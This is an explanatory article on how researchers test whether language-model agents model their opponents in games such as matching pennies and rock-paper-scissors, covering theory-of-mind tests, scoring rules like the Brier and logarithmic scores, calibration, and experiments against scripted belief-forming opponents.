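# Do language-model agents understand their opponents? Testing stated beliefs against behaviour in games

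## What it means for an agent to model its opponent

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of a situation and chooses what to do next. Researchers let such agents play games against fixed programs, people and each other. During a game, they can also ask the agent what the other player wants, believes and will do on the next move. The agent nearly always gives an answer. What it says about the other player, either in reply to a question or in its reasoning before a move, is a *stated belief*. It is hard to find out whether a stated belief is any good, because a language model can easily write a fluent sentence about an opponent's plans even when the sentence is wrong.

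The ability at issue is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. The term comes from psychology. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, used it for attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because assuming that they exist makes it possible to predict behaviour.

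Researchers disagree about what it takes for a language model to have theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the dispute to two definitions. Under the first, a model has theory of mind if its answers match people's answers. The second also requires the model to reach those answers by the same kind of computation. A lookup table of products, for example, can give the right answers without multiplying anything. Tests in games bear mostly on the first definition, because they show what an agent says and does but not the computation behind it.

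Beliefs about minds can be nested. A first-order belief is about what another player thinks or wants, such as *she wants to match my coin*. A second-order belief is about what that player believes about oneself, such as *she thinks I am going to play heads* or, with one more level of nesting, *she thinks I expect her to play heads*. Psychologists usually reserve "second-order" for the deeper nesting, as in "Mary believes that John knows where the chocolate is". Children begin to pass spoken first-order tests at around four and take another one to three years to pass second-order ones, according to *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*.

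Researchers number the orders of theory of mind differently. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, count a person's own mental state as the first order, while others start from zero. GPT-4 got 92.9% of what they call sixth-order statements right, against 82.1% for adults, though the difference was not statistically significant.

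### Why stories do not settle it

Those questions were about short stories, as most tests of theory of mind in language models have been. Such tests follow the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists devised for children. In the version that Hu and colleagues give, Sally leaves her sandwich on the table and goes out, Anne moves it under the couch, and the test asks where Sally will look when she returns. Answering "on the table" requires separating Sally's false belief from the facts. Recent models rarely get such questions wrong. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave first-order and second-order versions to four models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and to one of the four with its reasoning switched off. Grok-3-mini made the only error, on a second-order story.

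A score like that says little about a live opponent. The stories are familiar, for one thing. De Haan and colleagues found models remarking in mid-reasoning that they had a classic false-belief test in front of them, and Hu and colleagues warn that developers may patch a closed model on each published counterexample, so that scores rise while the method underneath stays as it was. (De Haan and colleagues doubt that recognition explains everything, since the newer models also do well on other kinds of story.)

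Small changes to a story can also undo a correct answer. Earlier models, told that a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" was transparent, still predicted that someone who read the label would expect chocolate. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that earlier studies commonly found some sensitivity to what a character believes, but that it broke down when the story changed slightly. De Haan and colleagues wrote new alterations of the same sort. Newer models handled most of them, but nearly all failed on two kinds. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out, and Claude concluded that Adu would look on the chest. This is wrong, presumably because a flower lying on a suitcase is in plain view. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on altered stories, so a mistake here may be a failure to picture the room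 and have little to do with understanding other minds.

Story-based tests also give the model all the evidence before asking the question, and its answer has no effect on the story. In a repeated game, as Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) note in *Beyond Successful Play*, each action changes both the payoff and what the agent observes next, and an opponent that is predicting the agent can adapt too. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which presents an arena where language models play one another, likewise argues that an agent in a game has to keep revising its beliefs about players who are reasoning about it. The difference shows up in scores. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) moved the testing from stories to multi-turn conversations and reports a significant gap between models' performance on the two.

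### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which an opponent is worth modelling. Two players each choose heads or tails in secret, then reveal their choices together. The matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if the coins agree and loses one to the mismatcher if they differ. Xie and colleagues use the same game but call it hide-and-seek, with a seeker who tries to match and a hider who tries not to.

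Heads and tails are the *actions*. A *strategy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "always heads" or "repeat the opponent's last move". In a *mixed strategy*, the player chooses at random with set probabilities, such as heads 70% of the time. A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the player believes the opponent will do.

Suppose the matcher believes that the opponent will play heads with probability *q*. Heads then earns +1 with probability *q* and −1 with probability 1 − *q*, an average of 2*q* − 1. Tails earns an average of 1 − 2*q*. So the matcher should always play heads if *q* is above one half and always play tails if it is below, and the mismatcher should do the reverse. Against an opponent who plays heads in 70% of rounds, a matcher who always plays heads earns an average of 0.4 points a round, while one who copies the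 opponent's 70–30 mix earns only 0.16.

At *q* = ½, neither action is better. If both players mix evenly, neither can gain by changing strategy, and no other pair of strategies has this property. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) observe in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* that the expected result is a draw if even one player mixes evenly.

### Winning is weak evidence

An agent that wins this game might understand its opponent or might just be lucky. Over 50 rounds, a player who chooses by tossing a coin will win 30 or more about one time in ten. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) objects that win rate combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck in one number.

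An agent can also do respectably by playing a safe default. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, point out that not losing is easy, because a player can always randomise, whereas noticing that the opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard. An agent that holds a strong opponent to a draw may therefore have no model of that opponent. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, describe an extreme case from rock-paper-scissors. The opponent played rock 100 times in a row, and common open-source models still spread their own moves about evenly over the three options, though they could predict the next rock reasonably well.

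A fixed preference is enough to win against some opponents. *Reading wild minds* (2017) describes an experiment in which primates looked for a piece of fruit in one of two hands. One of the opponents favoured the same hand in 65% of trials. An animal that always reached to that side would have won 65% of the time, and it might have had that preference before the game began.

The classic example of winning without any theory of the opponent dates from the 1950s, when David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Laboratories, each built a relay machine to play matching pennies against their colleagues. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) recreates both in software and explains how they worked. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the opponent had won or lost the play before last, whether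 they had then repeated or changed their choice, and whether they had won or lost the last play. For each situation, the machine stored whether the opponent had repeated or changed their choice the last two times it arose. If the opponent had done the same thing both times, the machine bet that they would do it again. Otherwise it played at random.

That comes to sixteen bits of memory about the opponent, and Shannon called the result a mind-reading machine. It does not represent what the opponent wants or believes. Hagelbarger's slightly more elaborate version won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or about 53%, which is far more than luck would explain over so many plays. When the builders connected the two machines, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45.

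Tian and colleagues later wrote a program that does try to work out how its human opponent is reasoning, and it beat 27 of 30 volunteers. The score alone does not reveal whether a program is modelling its opponent, and neither does a single move. In their scheme, a level-0 matcher expects the opponent to repeat its last move, a level-1 matcher plays the best response to a level-0 opponent, and so on upwards. With only two actions available, different levels often choose the same one. After a matcher has won a round with heads, for example, levels 0 and 3 both play heads again, while levels 1 and 2 both play tails.

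Riemer and colleagues hold that if an agent predicts its opponent well, it makes no practical difference whether it has an explicit model of the opponent's mind. That seems right if the goal is to build an agent that plays well. But someone who wants to know whether the agent's statements about its opponent are true has to check the statements themselves.

### Four kinds of statement, and what each needs

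An agent can state at least four different things about its opponent, and each needs its own *target*, which is what researchers score the statement against.

| What the agent states | Example | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | "It will play heads." | The move the opponent then makes |
| The probability of that action | "It will play heads with probability 0.7." | The true probability, where researchers know the opponent's rule; otherwise its moves over many rounds |
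| The opponent's belief about the agent | "It thinks I will play tails." | A belief that the opponent's program explicitly computes |
| The opponent's intent | "It keeps playing heads so that I will count on heads." | An assigned role, or the opponent's own account of its purpose |

The first two are *forecasts*. Every game shows the opponent's next action, so researchers can always check a prediction against it, but a single action is a noisy target. If the opponent plays heads 70% of the time, an agent that knows this and predicts heads in every round will still be wrong in three rounds out of ten on average. The probability itself is a better target, but researchers can look it up only when the opponent is a *scripted opponent*, a program whose decision rule they know. With a person or another language model, they see only the moves and have to score the agent's stated probabilities against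 those.

Xie and colleagues distinguish the probability of an opponent's action from the opponent's belief about the agent. These can differ, since a mismatcher that is confident the agent will play heads will play tails. An agent may forecast that tails correctly just because tails has been frequent lately, without any estimate of what the opponent expects. To detect this, researchers need an opponent that stores its expectation as a number they can read, as some scripted opponents do.

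Intent is harder to establish. In matching pennies, the rules fix what each player wants, so an agent only has to guess its opponent's tactics. In games with hidden roles, researchers assign each player's goal and can check the agent's guess against it. In other games, they can ask the opponent about its intent if it is a language model. A player's *stated intent* is what it writes about its purpose in making a move, and this text can serve as the target for the agent's guess.

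An agent can correctly infer its opponent's intent and still not know the opponent's next move. For example, a mismatcher that plays heads to make the agent expect heads may play heads again to strengthen that expectation, or switch to tails to exploit it.

### When the target is a sentence

A stated intent and the agent's guess at it are both free text, so a simple equality check can't score the guess. Older automatic measures compare wording, which is misleading here. "It wants me to expect heads" and "it wants me to expect tails" differ by one word but describe opposite plans, while two accounts of the same bluff may share almost no words. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) argues more generally that fixed rules cannot handle free-form text, that measures of word similarity miss too much of it, and that human experts, though still the gold standard,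 are too slow and expensive.

So researchers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that is given a text and scoring instructions and returns a score or a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) proposed the method for evaluating chatbots and found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That figure measures agreement about which chatbot reply people prefer, so it doesn't show how well judges can tell whether two sentences describe the same plan.

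To score a guess about intent, the judge rates how well the agent's guess reflects the opponent's stated intent. The stated intent serves as a reference answer, an arrangement that *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes. The judge need not consider the move the opponent then makes.

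## How a forecast is scored against what happened

Once the opponent moves, a forecast of that move can be scored with simple arithmetic, without a judge. The choice of scoring rule matters because the same agent can look perceptive under one rule and worse than useless under another.

The simplest measure is the *hit rate*, the share of moves that the agent predicted correctly. If the agent states a probability, researchers count a hit when the action it called more likely occurs, and half a hit when it said exactly 50%. Suppose an opponent chooses between actions 1 and 0 and plays action 1 with probability 0.7 in every round. An agent that always gives action 1 a 51% chance and one that always gives it a 99% chance both have an expected hit rate of 70%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, point out that a score of this kind cannot distinguish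 between forecasts on the same side of its threshold. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) rejects it for the same reason as a way of comparing models of how people play. To pick a move in matching pennies, an agent only needs to know which of its opponent's actions is more likely, but the hit rate is too coarse to show how accurate the agent's belief is.

### Scoring the probability

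The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if action 1 occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

If the true probability of action 1 is *p*, the forecast scores (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*. The expected score is therefore

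*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, which *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) calls the score's divergence. The second comes from the opponent's own randomness, and no forecaster can reduce it. For the opponent above, the expected score is (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21, which gives 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1.0. An agent that is certain of action 1 every time is right in 70% of rounds but does worse on this score than one that always forecasts 50%.

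| Forecast for action 1 | Expected hit rate | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Squared error against the true 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 30% | 0.300 | 0.795 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.040 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 0.273 | 0.935 | 0.063 |
| 1.00 | 70% | 0.300 | infinite | 0.090 |

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best possible expected score by stating the probability it believes, and *strictly proper* if every other answer has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, as the formula shows. The hit rate is proper but not strictly so, since forecasts of 0.7 and 0.95 score the same. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. Against this opponent its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which keeps falling until *q* reaches 1, so an agent that believed 0.7 would score best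 by forecasting 1. The mark an LLM judge gives to a sentence about intent is not guaranteed to be proper either.

The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the action that occurred. It is also strictly proper, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. If an agent gives zero probability to an action that then occurs, its score for that forecast is infinite, and so is its average, however good its other forecasts were. This happened to one of four solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compare, although the Brier score ranked it above another. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin".

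Under every proper rule the truth is the best forecast, but two proper rules can rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that more data does not remove the difference. In the table, the Brier score ranks 0.95 above 0.40, and the logarithmic score reverses that order. A researcher has to decide whether being overconfident in the right direction is worse than leaning slightly the wrong way.

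When the opponent is scripted, researchers can compare the forecast with the true probability instead of the actual moves. The average of (*q* − *p*)² is the *mean squared error*. It leaves out the part of the Brier score that the agent cannot control, which can be most of the score. On 60 recorded matches that Xie and colleagues set aside for testing, always answering 0.5 gave a mean squared error of about 0.059 against the scripted opponents' true probabilities. The Brier score for that answer is always 0.25. By the formula above, an agent that knew every probability exactly would have an expected Brier score of about 0.19 on those moves. The gap between the two Brier scores is about 0.06, so luck in the opponents' moves can easily hide differences between agents that score within this range.

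If nobody knows the opponent's rule but the same situation comes up many times, researchers can compare the forecast with the observed frequencies of the opponent's choices. d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, recommend the squared distance between the two, partly because it is zero when the forecast matches the data, while the best possible Brier score depends on how mixed the observed choices were. In a long repeated game, the same history hardly ever occurs twice. But a language-model opponent, unlike a person, can be given the same recorded history many times, so researchers could estimate its probabilities by counting its answers.

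Some games have ordered actions, such as the rungs of an escalation ladder. If the opponent chooses rung 6, a prediction of 5 is a near miss and a prediction of 1 is not, but the hit rate counts both as failures. The *mean absolute error* is the average number of steps between the predicted and the actual action. The forecast that minimises it in expectation is the median, which can conceal a lot. Against an opponent that plays rung 3 with probability 0.6 and rung 8 with probability 0.4, the best single answer is 3, and it carries no hint of the possible jump to 8. (d'Eon and colleagues use the same name for something else, the summed distance between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies.)

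### The ceiling on a hit rate

An opponent's randomness limits how often any agent can predict it correctly. If an opponent chooses between two actions and plays action 1 with probability *p*, independently each time, the highest expected hit rate is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, the opponent plays each action with probability 1/2, so every forecaster expects to be right half the time, whether it has a perfect model of the opponent or tosses a coin. A hit rate of 50% against this opponent is therefore not a failure, and a rate well above 50% would have to be luck.

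The highest accuracy a forecast can reach depends on the opponent. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied rock-paper-scissors against scripted opponents. Some of these opponents follow a fixed rule in 90% of rounds, such as playing whatever beats the other player's last move. Someone who worked out the rule would predict nine moves in ten correctly, compared with one in three by guessing.

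Payoffs also change the highest accuracy a forecast can reach. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six language models a version of matching pennies in which one player, Row, wins a larger prize for matching on one of the two actions. In equilibrium, Row still mixes evenly, but the probabilities of the opponent, Column, change. When the multiplier on Row's prize is 8, Column should choose Left only one time in eight, so always predicting Right is correct 87.5% of the time and requires no insight into Column.

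Equilibrium describes how players ought to act, but Foster's models acted differently. With reasoning switched on and the multiplier at 8, they chose the big-prize action as Row in 95 to 99.7% of replies, whereas the equilibrium rate is 50%. With a multiplier of 2, their choices split about evenly, but only because Foster varied the order in which the prompt listed the actions. Gemma 4, one of the six models, picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. An agent that knew the order could have predicted every one of those choices, while an agent that answered 50% based on theory would have looked well calibrated but predicted them no better than chance. These were one-off choices with no history, and models may behave differently over a long match. Still, a researcher who attributes a 50% hit rate to equilibrium play should first check that the opponent was actually randomising.

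Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, show how to estimate from data the greatest accuracy a forecast can reach. They asked people to make up random-looking strings of eight coin flips, then tried to forecast the eighth flip from the first seven. For each of the 128 possible openings, they recorded how often heads came next. With nearly 22,000 strings, the resulting table comes close to the best forecast anyone could make from the openings alone. Its Brier score was 0.2441, where zero is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The better of two psychological theories scored 0.2492, which is 14% of the possible improvement over always saying 50%.

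*Completeness* is the model's improvement over a naive rule divided by the best achievable improvement. Against the opponent that plays action 1 with probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.22 and a completeness of 75%. The best achievable improvement assumes a forecast uses only the information in the table. Knowing who made up a string, or how fast they typed it, might increase it.

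### Baselines

A score also needs a floor, and three simple rules usually provide it:

- **Constant:** give the same probability every time, such as 50%, or one third in rock-paper-scissors.
- **Past frequency:** forecast the share of earlier rounds in which the opponent chose the action. Xie and colleagues use a smoothed version, which keeps the forecast away from 0 and 1 when the history is short.
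- **Repeat the last move:** predict whatever the opponent did last time.

Against the opponent that plays one move with probability 0.7, a forecast based on past frequency soon settles near 0.7 and approaches the best possible Brier score of 0.21. An agent can match that score by counting the opponent's past moves. Predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move is right 58% of the time, the chance that two successive moves match (0.7² + 0.3²). That rule has a Brier score of 0.42 when its predictions are stated with certainty.

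The ranking of these rules depends on the opponent. If the opponent repeats itself in long runs, predicting its last move is hard to beat. If it strictly alternates, that prediction is always wrong, the past frequency of each move stays near 50%, and an agent that notices the alternation easily beats all three rules. Like Shannon's machine, the agent could do this with no idea of what the opponent wants. A margin over a baseline also means more when the baseline predicts well. Wang and colleagues scored computer programs on how well they predicted the moves of people and language models. They compared the programs with the equilibrium forecast of one third for each move, and also with two stronger baselines, a learning model from behavioural game theory and a neural network. For matching pennies, the rule in Shannon's machine would be a similarly strong baseline.

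Researchers should score baselines on exactly the same moves as the agent and let them use only earlier rounds, as Xie and colleagues do. They should also check which version of the Brier score a paper reports. Some papers sum the squared errors over all actions, which doubles the score in a two-action game. A forecast that gives each action a 50% chance then scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

### Calibration

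A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can easily achieve it without knowing much about its opponent. For example, an opponent might win half its rounds and play action 1 with probability 0.9 after a win and 0.1 after a loss. An agent that always gives action 1 a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, because action 1 occurs half the time, but it has missed that the opponent's action depends on whether it won the previous round.

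The constant forecast lacks *discrimination*, meaning that it does not differ between situations where the action is likely and those where it is not. Dimitriadis and colleagues split an average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the events themselves. In this example the uncertainty is 0.25. The constant forecast has neither miscalibration nor discrimination, so it scores 0.25. For an agent that says 0.9 and 0.1 at the right times, discrimination lowers the score by 0.16, to 0.09. An agent that sees the pattern but exaggerates it, saying 1 and 0, has the same discrimination, but miscalibration adds 0.01, so it scores 0.10. The split is useful because researchers can correct an agent that exaggerates by adjusting its numbers, but no adjustment will help one that cannot tell the situations apart.

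### Why a match counts as one observation

Twenty matches of 50 rounds yield 1,000 forecasts, but these contain less information than 1,000 separate experiments would. Within a match, the opponent keeps the same rule, each forecast draws on the same growing history, and an agent that misreads its opponent in round 5 may keep misreading it until round 50.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured how much this kind of dependence matters in ordinary language-model tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once Miller allowed for the grouping. On another it was only 10% larger. If an agent predicted 55% of 1,000 moves correctly and the moves were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 58%, which excludes the 50% expected by chance. With a standard error three times as large, the interval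 would run from about 46% to 64%, which includes 50%.

Xie and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole matches. From 20 matches, they draw 20 at random with repeats allowed, keep all the rounds of each, and compute the average score. They do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Resampling single moves would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. When two agents forecast the same recorded matches, it also helps to use the difference between their scores on each move, because some moves are hard for any agent to forecast and that shared difficulty cancels out. The resulting interval covers only variation between matches, not how the agent's score would change with a different prompt or after another training run.

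### A combined loss for an observer

*Observer, Not Player* (December 2025) applies several of these scores to a language model that watches rock-paper-scissors without playing. The model sees up to 50 past rounds between two scripted players and picks each player's strategy from a list of 19. The list includes "always paper", mixtures such as half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, and reactive rules such as copying the opponent's last move. The scores compare the first player's probabilities of winning, drawing and losing under the two strategies the model picked with those under the true strategies.

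Three measures compare the forecast with the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is the expected logarithmic score of the forecast when outcomes follow the true probabilities. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The expected-value error is the squared difference between the true and forecast advantage, where the advantage is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The Union Loss is the average of the three measures after rescaling.

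The true probabilities minimise all three losses, so they also minimise the average, but the size of the average is hard to interpret. Even a perfect forecast has a cross-entropy above zero unless the outcome is certain, so the best attainable loss varies between pairs of players. The summed Brier score can reach 2, but the paper treats its range as 0 to 1, so it can count for more in the average than intended.

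A model can also forecast outcomes perfectly while being wrong about both players, and no weighting would fix this. For example, two players who always choose rock draw every round, as do two who always choose scissors, so a model that mistook one pair for the other would still predict every outcome correctly. The *strategy identification rate* detects this error because it measures the share of rounds in which the model named both strategies correctly.

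The experiment tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 over 200 rounds in each of three match-ups.

| Match-up | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rock against always paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Two different mixtures | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| A mixture against a reactive rule | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

The losses rank the models in much the same order. In the match-up between two mixtures, o3's Brier score fell close to zero after 40 to 60 rounds, but a forecast of one third for each outcome would also score close to zero, about 0.014 on a scale that goes up to 2, because the true probabilities of a win, draw and loss are about 25%, 42% and 33%. This probably also explains why GPT-4o-mini's Brier score was low and flat in the same match-up even though it wrote that a player preferred paper and therefore fitted the "rock-biased" strategy. The identification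 rates, 41.5% against zero, separate the two models far better.

Identification accuracy also has a limit, because a player's moves can happen to fit a wrong strategy better than the true one. At round 100 of the first match-up, o3 counted 24 rocks, 17 papers and 9 scissors from the rock-favouring player and named a strategy with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. The true probabilities were 50%, 25% and 25%, so the answer was scored as wrong, even though o3's strategy fits those 50 moves better. Some of o3's misses were therefore reasonable inferences from an unrepresentative sample.

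The near-zero rates against the reactive rule look like a failure to notice that one player was responding to the other, but they are hard to interpret because the paper describes the reactive rule's opponent inconsistently. Its catalogue lists that opponent as uniformly random, while its description of the experiment says the opponent favoured paper.

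## Experiments with scripted opponents whose beliefs are known

The scripted players in *Observer, Not Player* follow strategies but hold no beliefs. A program that plays rock half the time doesn't predict the other player's move, so an observer can be tested only on the program's moves. Xie and colleagues used opponents that calculate, before each move, how likely the other player is to choose each action. The simulator stores these probabilities, so researchers can compare them with what a language model says its opponent expects.

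The game is hide-and-seek, a version of matching pennies. Each live test has 20 matches of 50 rounds, with the language model as either seeker (the matcher) or hider. The model sees the rules and all earlier rounds, but the prompt does not identify the kind of opponent it faces.

### How the opponents form beliefs

The opponents come from *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), and Xie and colleagues ran them with tomsup, a Python package for simulating such players. The programs are ordered by level (ToM0, ToM1, ToM2 and so on), and each reasons about players at lower levels.

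ToM0 attributes no beliefs to anyone. It assumes that the other player has some tendency to choose action 1, which may drift over time, and it keeps an estimate of that tendency and a measure of its own uncertainty. After each round it applies a simple correction:

new estimate = old estimate + uncertainty × (move − predicted probability)

ToM0 codes the move as 1 or 0 and stores its estimate in log-odds, which keeps the resulting probability between 0 and 1. Surprising moves shift the estimate most, especially when the uncertainty is high. The volatility setting, which is the assumed rate of drift in the opponent's tendency, keeps the uncertainty from shrinking to zero.

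The estimate gives the opponent's belief *b*, the probability with which it expects the agent to play action 1. The program then works out the expected payoff of each of its own actions. If it is the hider and *b* is 0.6, action 1 is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points and action 0 is worth +0.2. It usually picks the better action but not always. Its probability of playing action 1 is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*β*))

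where *d* is the payoff of action 1 minus the payoff of action 0, and the temperature *β* sets how random the choice is. With *d* = −0.4 and a temperature of 0.5, *p* is about 0.31. So the simulator has two true values for this round, a belief of 0.6 and an action probability of 0.31, before it draws the actual move at random.

ToM1 assumes that its opponent is a ToM0. It uses its own past moves to work out what a ToM0 would expect it to do, and predicts the opponent's next move from that. It is not given the opponent's volatility or temperature, so it estimates them as it plays. ToM2 allows for its opponent being either a ToM0 or a ToM1. It keeps a probability for each type, and after each move it raises the probability of the type that was more likely to make that move.

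In the version that Xie and colleagues used, a ToM0's state consists of 2 numbers, a ToM1's of 13 and a ToM2's of 37. Two opponents can have the same *b* and *p* in one round and still react differently to the next move, so an agent that knew *b* exactly could not always calculate *b* for the next round.

Some evidence suggests that thinking about an opponent's mind helps people against these programs. Devaine and colleagues analysed 26 people who played each of four programs twice, for 60 rounds each time, once as hide-and-seek with what they took to be other players and once as a choice between two slot machines. Averaged over the four programs, people made 1.8 more right choices than wrong ones in the hide-and-seek version, but 1.3 fewer right choices than wrong ones in the casino version. The framing made no difference against a random program with a 65% bias, which had no reasoning to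 infer. Even with the hide-and-seek framing, people only broke even against ToM2.

Still, much of these programs' behaviour can be predicted without reference to beliefs. When Devaine and colleagues ran the programs against a random player, a regression on both players' recent moves predicted 86% of ToM0's choices and 72% of the most sophisticated program's.

Xie and colleagues also included three simpler opponents. One plays at random with a fixed bias, one gradually learns which action has earned higher rewards (Q-learning), and one repeats its move after a win and changes it after a loss (win-stay/lose-shift).

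### Three kinds of test

In *live play*, the agent chooses moves, the opponent learns from them, and the score is the payoff. In a *fixed history*, researchers take a recorded match, stop before each round, and ask the model for the opponent's action probability, belief, or both. The answers don't affect later rounds, so every model gets the same evidence.

In the remaining tests, Xie and colleagues gave the model information that it would normally have to infer. Sometimes this was the opponent's *specification*, meaning its type, its settings, its starting values and a description of the numbers that make up its state, but not its current belief or the rules for updating it. In other tests, they supplied the update rules or the current belief itself. If a model does well with the belief in its prompt and badly without it, it can use a belief but has trouble inferring one.

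### Playing

Several language models did much worse against ToM2 than random play, which would average zero. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, lost 13.0 points a match as seeker and 16.1 as hider. The much smaller 3B version lost less, 4.9 and 11.1. Gemma 4 with reasoning switched on roughly broke even as hider, at −1.8, but in the same role it earned 43.9 of a possible 50 points against win-stay/lose-shift, which a player can beat using only a rule about the previous round.

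Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, improved play. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions, each labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Against ToM2, its average result as seeker went from a loss of 13.5 points a match to a gain of 2.3, and its average loss as hider shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. These gains are large, but they only bring the model to about the level of a player who chooses moves by coin toss. Over 20 matches, such a player's average would fall within about three points of zero 19 times out of 20. The trained model may have learned to predict ToM2, or it may just have become harder for ToM2 to predict. Either change would produce the same payoff.

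The same ambiguity appears in a larger experiment. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used an inspection game in which the model plays an employee who can work or shirk, and a program plays an employer who can inspect or not. The program adapts to what the employee seems to expect. For three models, the study compared an ordinary prompt with a procedure that had the model predict the employer's move, then used the best reply to that prediction as the model's choice.

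All three models earned more under the prediction prompt, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse, yet Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Sohail and colleagues credit the gains to better reasoning about the opponent. Much of the benefit may instead have come from less repetitive play, which fits the poor predictions better. Under the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%, and making nearly the same choice every time is a poor strategy against a program that learns. Under the prediction prompt, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds.

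Asking for a prediction first does not always help, either. In Xie and colleagues' game, a format that asked for the opponent's strategy and next move before the agent's own move raised GPT-5.4's payoff as hider against ToM2 by 9.0 points a match. Against win-stay/lose-shift, the same kind of format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's payoff by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider, though that comparison used older runs with somewhat different prompts.

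Stronger models with reasoning can do well against these opponents. Sohail and colleagues also had GPT-5 play 40-round games of rock-paper-scissors against programs of three depths. It earned more than people did, and its earnings rose against deeper opponents, while those of people and DeepSeek fell. Wang and colleagues also report that frontier models beat rock-paper-scissors programs more often than people do. The losses to ToM2 therefore don't show what the best models can do, especially as Xie and colleagues ran GPT-5.4's live matches with its reasoning switched off. But nobody asked GPT-5 what its opponents expected. Sohail and colleagues estimated its beliefs about their depth by fitting a model of decision-making to its choices, and a good fit does not establish that GPT-5 reasons that way.

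### Predicting and tracking beliefs

On fixed histories, Xie and colleagues could check the forecasts and belief reports against the simulator's true values. The table gives the mean squared errors, next to the error of always answering 50%.

| Model and what it had to estimate | Matches | Error | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to play: action probability | 6 | 0.131 | 0.052 |
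| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to play: opponent's belief | 6 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to forecast, specification supplied: action probability | 60 | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.4, history only: opponent's belief | 24 | 0.027 | 0.013 |

The first two rows are for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give the opponent's strategy and next move along with its own move. It too played better against ToM2 after training. Its forecasts also improved, from an error of 0.168, but they remained much worse than a constant 50%. Within matches, they even tended to move in the opposite direction to the true probability. (For these forecasts, the researchers used the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens "0" and "1", so they are not quite stated beliefs.)

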